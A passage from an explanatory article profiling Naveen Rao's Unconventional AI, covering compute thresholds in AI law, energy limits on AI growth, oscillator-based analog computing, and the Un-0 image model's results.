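MosaicML's own work had already exposed a weakness in the threshold. In May 2023, Clark (2023) drew a policy lesson from the company's Stable Diffusion prices in *Import AI 328*: once a model exists, people quickly find ways to make it smaller and cheaper to develop. A fixed number of operations therefore produces a more capable model every year.

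LawAI, a legal research group, expects any threshold to become obsolete and wants lawmakers to make updates quick and easy. But a lower threshold would bring back the burden on smaller developers that the high one avoided. A threshold of 10^24 operations, without a cost test, would have covered DBRX. Coverage under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also depends on company size. Its duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A startup the size of MosaicML would therefore be exempt, however efficient its training became.

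## How far does he think today's AI can go without new hardware?

At MosaicML, Rao made AI cheaper by improving the software. He now argues that better software won't be enough, because within a few years the supply of electricity will stop AI from growing on present computers. He has repeated this argument in many places since December 2025. He has said much less in public about a separate claim, that today's models lack something general intelligence needs. Unconventional AI's hardware is supposed to help with both problems, but either claim could be true without the other.

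### What language models might lack

Rao's earliest known forecasts come from ARK Invest's *The Evolution of AI Models with Naveen Rao of MosaicML*, a podcast episode released on 19 January 2023. Its notes list only the topics of his predictions, which were the number, size and function of AI models and how fast costs would fall, and the episode has no transcript. According to the notes, he recommended smaller models where possible, which were also what MosaicML sold.

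He also discussed data limits. Larger models need more text, and the supply of good human writing is finite. Rao explained one way round this, synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. A shortage of text has not stopped models from improving since the programme.

No dated X post by Rao about LLM reasoning was found, nor was a date by which he expects AGI or a definition of it. He comes closest to addressing AGI in a December 2025 conversation with Bornstein, recorded at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The summary lists "the physics of causality and what it might mean for AGI" as a topic, and a16z's timecodes show that they spent about four minutes on whether the company's work brings AGI closer. Rao also told Sourcery that everything physical has dynamics and "has time associated with the physics", and that computing has not used this.

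These remarks suggest roughly this argument. A nerve cell changes continuously, and its state at one moment helps to cause its state at the next. A language model works through a sequence of words that has an order but no duration. It also learns largely from which words occur together, which can be a poor guide to causes. For example, a rooster crows before sunrise every day but does not cause the sunrise. A machine with time built into its workings might learn about causes more easily.

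One reply is that people write a great deal about causes, so a model can learn about them from text. An AI agent can also run its own experiments, such as changing a line of code to see whether a program still fails. Another reply is that an ordinary computer can simulate a system that changes over time. Unconventional AI's own model, Un-0, runs as this kind of simulation. New chips might run such systems much more efficiently, but that is different from giving AI an ability that digital computers cannot imitate.

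In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

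The proof shows that models on ordinary chips can produce long, original chains of reasoning, though Rao is not on record as denying this. It has little bearing on time and causality, because prime numbers do not change or cause anything, and Lean catches every invalid step at once, whereas a mistake in a factory or a hospital may go unnoticed for months. The proof also doesn't show whether there will be enough electricity to run such models everywhere.

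### Twenty watts and 160 gigawatts

Rao's energy argument starts from the brain. If 8 billion people each have a brain that runs on 20 watts, together they use 160 gigawatts. For comparison, Ingenia's *Memristors go mainstream* cites an April 2025 forecast by the International Energy Agency that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. That is an average of 108 gigawatts, about two thirds of what all human brains use.

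The brain proves that physics allows a very efficient thinking machine. It is a less reliable measure of how wasteful present AI is, because comparing their power use leaves out how much work each does. A brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour working day, and a processor that draws one kilowatt uses that much in under ten minutes. If a model on one such chip can finish a person's day's work in that time, it is already as efficient as the brain for that job.

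Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, according to an estimate cited in Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*. That much energy would power about 370 human brains for their first 20 years. But OpenAI had to train GPT-3 only once and could then copy it, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

### The warning about electricity

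In an X post that Dunne reproduced in *Unconventional AI becomes history's fastest unicorn*, Rao wrote that demand for AI is exponential while energy construction is linear. Demand that keeps doubling will eventually overtake an energy supply that grows by a fixed amount each year, so the dispute is about when that will happen.

Rao gave dates for his forecasts to the technology programme TBPN in *Naveen Rao's Unconventional AI raises $475M seed* (2025). Briefly's *Unconventional AI scores $475M to tackle AI's energy problem* excerpts an interview with The Register in which he took a longer view. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* reports that he returned to the subject when the company released Un-0. The table lists these forecasts alongside his earlier ones. GPUs (graphics processors) are the chips that run most AI.

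| Date | Source | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | ARK Invest | Number, size and function of models, and the rate of cost decline; wording not published | Nothing definite to check |
| Mid-2023 | Orrick | AI will assist professionals for the next three to five years | Agents now carry out some tasks alone; the period ends in 2028 |
| December 2025 | Briefly | "We can't produce that much more energy in the next 10 years" | Open until 2035 |
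| December 2025 | TBPN | An energy crisis in three to four years | Due between late 2028 and late 2029 |
| December 2025 | TBPN | Hardware ready to manufacture within five years | The company had a first test chip by October 2026 |
| Undated, after the December 2025 funding | Sourcery | On powering a trillion dollars of GPUs: "None of this is physically realizable" | Open; utilities are planning heavy spending |
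| June 2026 | The Next Web | Power will be the fundamental limit in the next few years | Open |

His two lead investors disagree somewhat about the urgency. Lightspeed's *Investing In Unconventional AI* (2025) repeats the figure of three to four years and attributes it to "some projections". a16z expects GPU computing to keep growing "for the foreseeable future" and presents new hardware as a long-term need for AI.

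"Physically" is probably too strong a word for the problem. Suppose a GPU costs $40,000 and draws one kilowatt. A trillion dollars would buy 25 million of them, which would need 25 gigawatts before cooling. That is a huge amount to build, but it is less than a quarter of the average power that the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use in 2030. American utilities plan to spend nearly $1.5 trillion by 2030, largely because of AI, according to The Next Web. Permits, power lines and turbines could still delay the work for years, so Rao may be right about a shortage even if he is wrong that nobody can fix it.

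Better algorithms also save electricity. Databricks reported a nearly fivefold annual gain in training efficiency. If that pace could continue, the gain would reach a thousandfold in a little over four years, sooner than Rao expects to have a product. Nobody knows whether it can. But savings from hardware and algorithms can multiply each other, so the strongest case for his hardware doesn't depend on algorithms ceasing to improve.

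A harder objection for Rao is that people usually respond to efficiency gains by using more, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Lightspeed gives this as a reason to invest, noting that each big fall in the cost of computing has widened its uses. A thousandfold gain would absorb about ten years of growth if demand for AI doubled every year, and about five if it doubled every six months. People could therefore still run short of power even if Rao's hardware did far more with each watt.

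### How far GPUs are from the physical limit

Rao also spoke at AI Ascent, a gathering of founders and researchers held on 20 April, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). In the talk, released on video in May, he estimated that GPUs are about a factor of a thousand from the physical limit.

The best-known limit of this kind comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

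Lightspeed says today's computers use 10 billion times as much energy as Landauer's limit, a gap ten million times larger than Rao's, so the two figures must measure different things. Caballo Compute's *Nonlinear Silicon* estimates that a GPU uses 5 to 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one multiplication and addition, which is 2 to 7 billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Comparing a whole operation with the erasure of a single bit therefore gives roughly Lightspeed's figure, although a multiplication involves many bits.

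Rao's figure implies a higher minimum, presumably one that includes the energy a real circuit needs to send signals reliably. His is the more cautious estimate. Krishnamoorthy set a goal of "1000x efficiency in 5 years" in his slides for *The next substrate for intelligence*, which he presented for Rao's company, Unconventional AI, in May 2026. If GPUs use only a thousand times the minimum energy, the company would have to reach that minimum to meet its goal.

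### Why moving data uses so much energy

Nearly all computers follow the von Neumann architecture, in which data moves between memory and a separate processor. A typical language model uses every one of its parameters to produce each token, so the chip has to fetch billions of numbers from memory.

Caballo Compute puts the energy needed to fetch one 32-bit number from main memory at 640 picojoules, about 170 times the energy needed for the arithmetic. For a model with a billion such parameters, fetching takes 0.64 joules per token and calculating takes about 0.004. Science Museum Group's *Dawn of green AI analogue microchips* gives a ratio of up to 10,000. Data centres reduce the waste by fetching a parameter once and using it for many customers' requests. With about 170 requests at a time, fetching would use about as much energy per request as the arithmetic.

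Analog computing, which uses the continuous physical behaviour of a circuit instead of digital numbers, can avoid the fetching altogether. In one common design, each parameter is the electrical conductance of a tiny device. The device multiplies this conductance by the voltage across it to produce a current, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up. IBM has built chips like this. Caballo Compute says the design gives a 500- to 2,000-fold saving per operation, but the Science Museum Group reports that IBM's earlier simulations suggested an advantage of only 40 to 140 times over the best GPUs.

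Unconventional AI also wants to abandon matrix multiplication. Krishnamoorthy's slides describe a cycle in which researchers use it because chips do it well, and chipmakers make chips better at it because researchers use it. The company wants a physical process to produce the answer instead, and the one it has tried publicly is the synchronisation of oscillators.

### How oscillators can compute

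An oscillator repeats a cycle, like a metronome. Its phase is the angle it has reached in the cycle. The Kuramoto model, the standard description of linked oscillators, gives the speed of each one as

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, ωᵢ is its natural speed, N is the number of oscillators and K is their coupling strength. The sine term makes an oscillator speed up when another is slightly ahead and slow down when the other is slightly behind.

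If two oscillators have natural speeds of 10 and 11 radians per second and a coupling of 2, the faster one pulls ahead until the sine of the angle between them is 1/2, which happens at 30 degrees. The coupling then speeds up the slower one by half a radian per second and slows the faster one by the same amount, so both continue at 10.5 with the angle fixed. With a coupling of 4, the angle would settle at about 14 degrees. With a coupling below 1, they would never lock together. The coupling determines the pattern that the oscillators settle into, so it can store what a network has learned.

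Training is the search for couplings that produce useful patterns. If the two oscillators should settle 20 degrees apart but settle 30 degrees apart, a training program would raise the coupling in small steps from 2 to about 2.9. A large network needs the same kind of correction for many couplings at once. Un-0 runs in PyTorch, standard software for neural networks, which can compute these corrections by backpropagation.

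Most image generators learn to remove noise step by step, and their training includes a correct answer for every step. During training, Un-0 can be scored only on its finished images. The company acknowledged that this requires a more complex measure of error, in a passage that a reader quoted on Hacker News, a programmers' forum.

### What Un-0 does

Unconventional AI released Un-0 on 25 June 2026. Live Science describes how it makes a picture:

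1. The program sets a large group of simulated oscillators to random phases.
2. It links them to a smaller group whose phases represent the wanted category, such as shoes or trains.
3. The oscillators run for a while, and the smaller group pulls the rest towards a pattern.
4. The program records all the phases, and a decoder turns them into coloured pixels.

The Un-0 series has six versions, with 1,024 to 16,384 oscillators, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*. Unconventional AI trained them on two standard collections of small images. The usual measure of image quality, Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of features that another neural network extracts from generated and real images. A lower score is better.

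| Image collection | Oscillators | FID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 1,024 | 11.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 4,096 | 8.76 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 6,656 | 8.41 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 16,384 | 6.74 |

These are Live Science's figures. Ramesh (2026), in *Naveen Rao’s startup launches oscillator-based AI model Un-0*, gives 8.86 instead of 8.76.

The Next Web called the results comparable to state-of-the-art systems such as Stable Diffusion. But the company compared Un-0 with early versions of today's methods, and said that conventional generators still produce better images and use their parameters more efficiently. Researchers had already used oscillators in similar ways. *Computing with oscillators from theoretical underpinnings to applications and demonstrators* (Todri-Sanial, Delacour and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier circuits and how they have been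 used to recognise patterns and solve optimisation problems. *Kuramoto Orientation Diffusion Models* (2025) used Kuramoto dynamics to generate images, with the clearest gains on fingerprints and textures.

Un-0 ran entirely as a simulation on conventional hardware, so its results show that coupled oscillators can learn to make recognisable pictures, but they don't measure how much energy a chip would use. Rao called it "the 'hello world' of a new kind of computer", after the trivial first program that beginners write. The company has since made a test chip, but no published result for Un-0 on that chip was found, so the thousandfold energy saving is still a projection.

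### Noise, precision and wiring

Columbia Engineering's *The Unbelievable Zombie Comeback of Analog Computing* reports that manufacturing tolerances limited the precision of old analog computers, which also got worse with age. The Component Club's *Are Analog ICs the Way Forward in AI?* (2025) lists noise, limited precision and difficulty of programming as the problems analog chips still face.

The company responds to concerns about noise by arguing that AI needs less exactness than accounting does. Its backers at a16z argue that training a model means approximating a probability distribution, so chips that behave probabilistically should suit the job. Schmidt Sciences' *Unconventional Compute* likewise bases a research programme on neural networks' tolerance for noise and low precision. This argument is good but incomplete, because a network needs the right randomness in the right place,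 and a faulty circuit may push every result in the same direction. Images are also a more forgiving test than text, which Un-0 does not generate, since a slightly wrong colour does little harm but one wrong character can break a computer program.

Programming analog chips is difficult because engineers must set physical devices to the values found in training. *Closing the accuracy gap between analog and digital AI* showed that a better way of setting analog memory let analog chips match digital ones on AI tasks. Rao's company intends to spare customers the programming by running its own chips and selling the results. Customers would send prompts and receive answers over an ordinary network connection.

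Readers on Hacker News raised a harder problem. The number of possible connections, or couplings, grows with the square of the number of oscillators. The largest Un-0 has 16,384 oscillators and therefore 268 million possible couplings, counting each direction separately. Ramesh reports that it has 322 million parameters, which suggests that most of them are couplings. At the same number of oscillators per pixel, a one-megapixel picture would need about 4 million oscillators and 18 trillion couplings. Other readers replied that oscillators don't correspond directly to pixels, that conventional networks also have very many connections, and that designers could stack smaller groups or connect only some pairs. These ideas are reasonable, but the company still has to show that they work on a chip.

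One reader also asked whether the couplings would be programmable. If the chip has to load them from memory, it again uses energy to move data. If they are permanent, the chip should be compared with a digital chip built for a single model, which is also very efficient. The decoder also limits the energy saving. If it and other digital parts used 1 percent of the energy of a present system, the whole machine could be at most 100 times as efficient, even if the oscillators used no energy.

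### Cheaper computing and AI risk

Rao does not appear to have publicly connected energy limits with AI risk. He presents energy as an engineering and business problem. But if he is right about the electricity supply, it will hold back the most powerful AI, and his company is trying to remove that limit.

Far cheaper computing would make powerful AI easier to build, for careless or hostile developers as well as careful ones. It would also weaken the cost argument from Cerebral Valley. If costs fell a thousandfold, Ghodsi's 1,000 model variants would cost $100 million instead of $100 billion, which many companies could pay. The real fall would be smaller, because electricity is only part of the cost of training. The company also plans to start with running models rather than training them, but lower running costs would still let an operator deploy many more agents for the same money.

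The hardware could also complicate regulation. Compute thresholds in law are set in arithmetic operations, but a set of oscillators settling into a pattern does not perform a definite number of them. If developers ever train large models on such machines, lawmakers will need another way to measure training compute.
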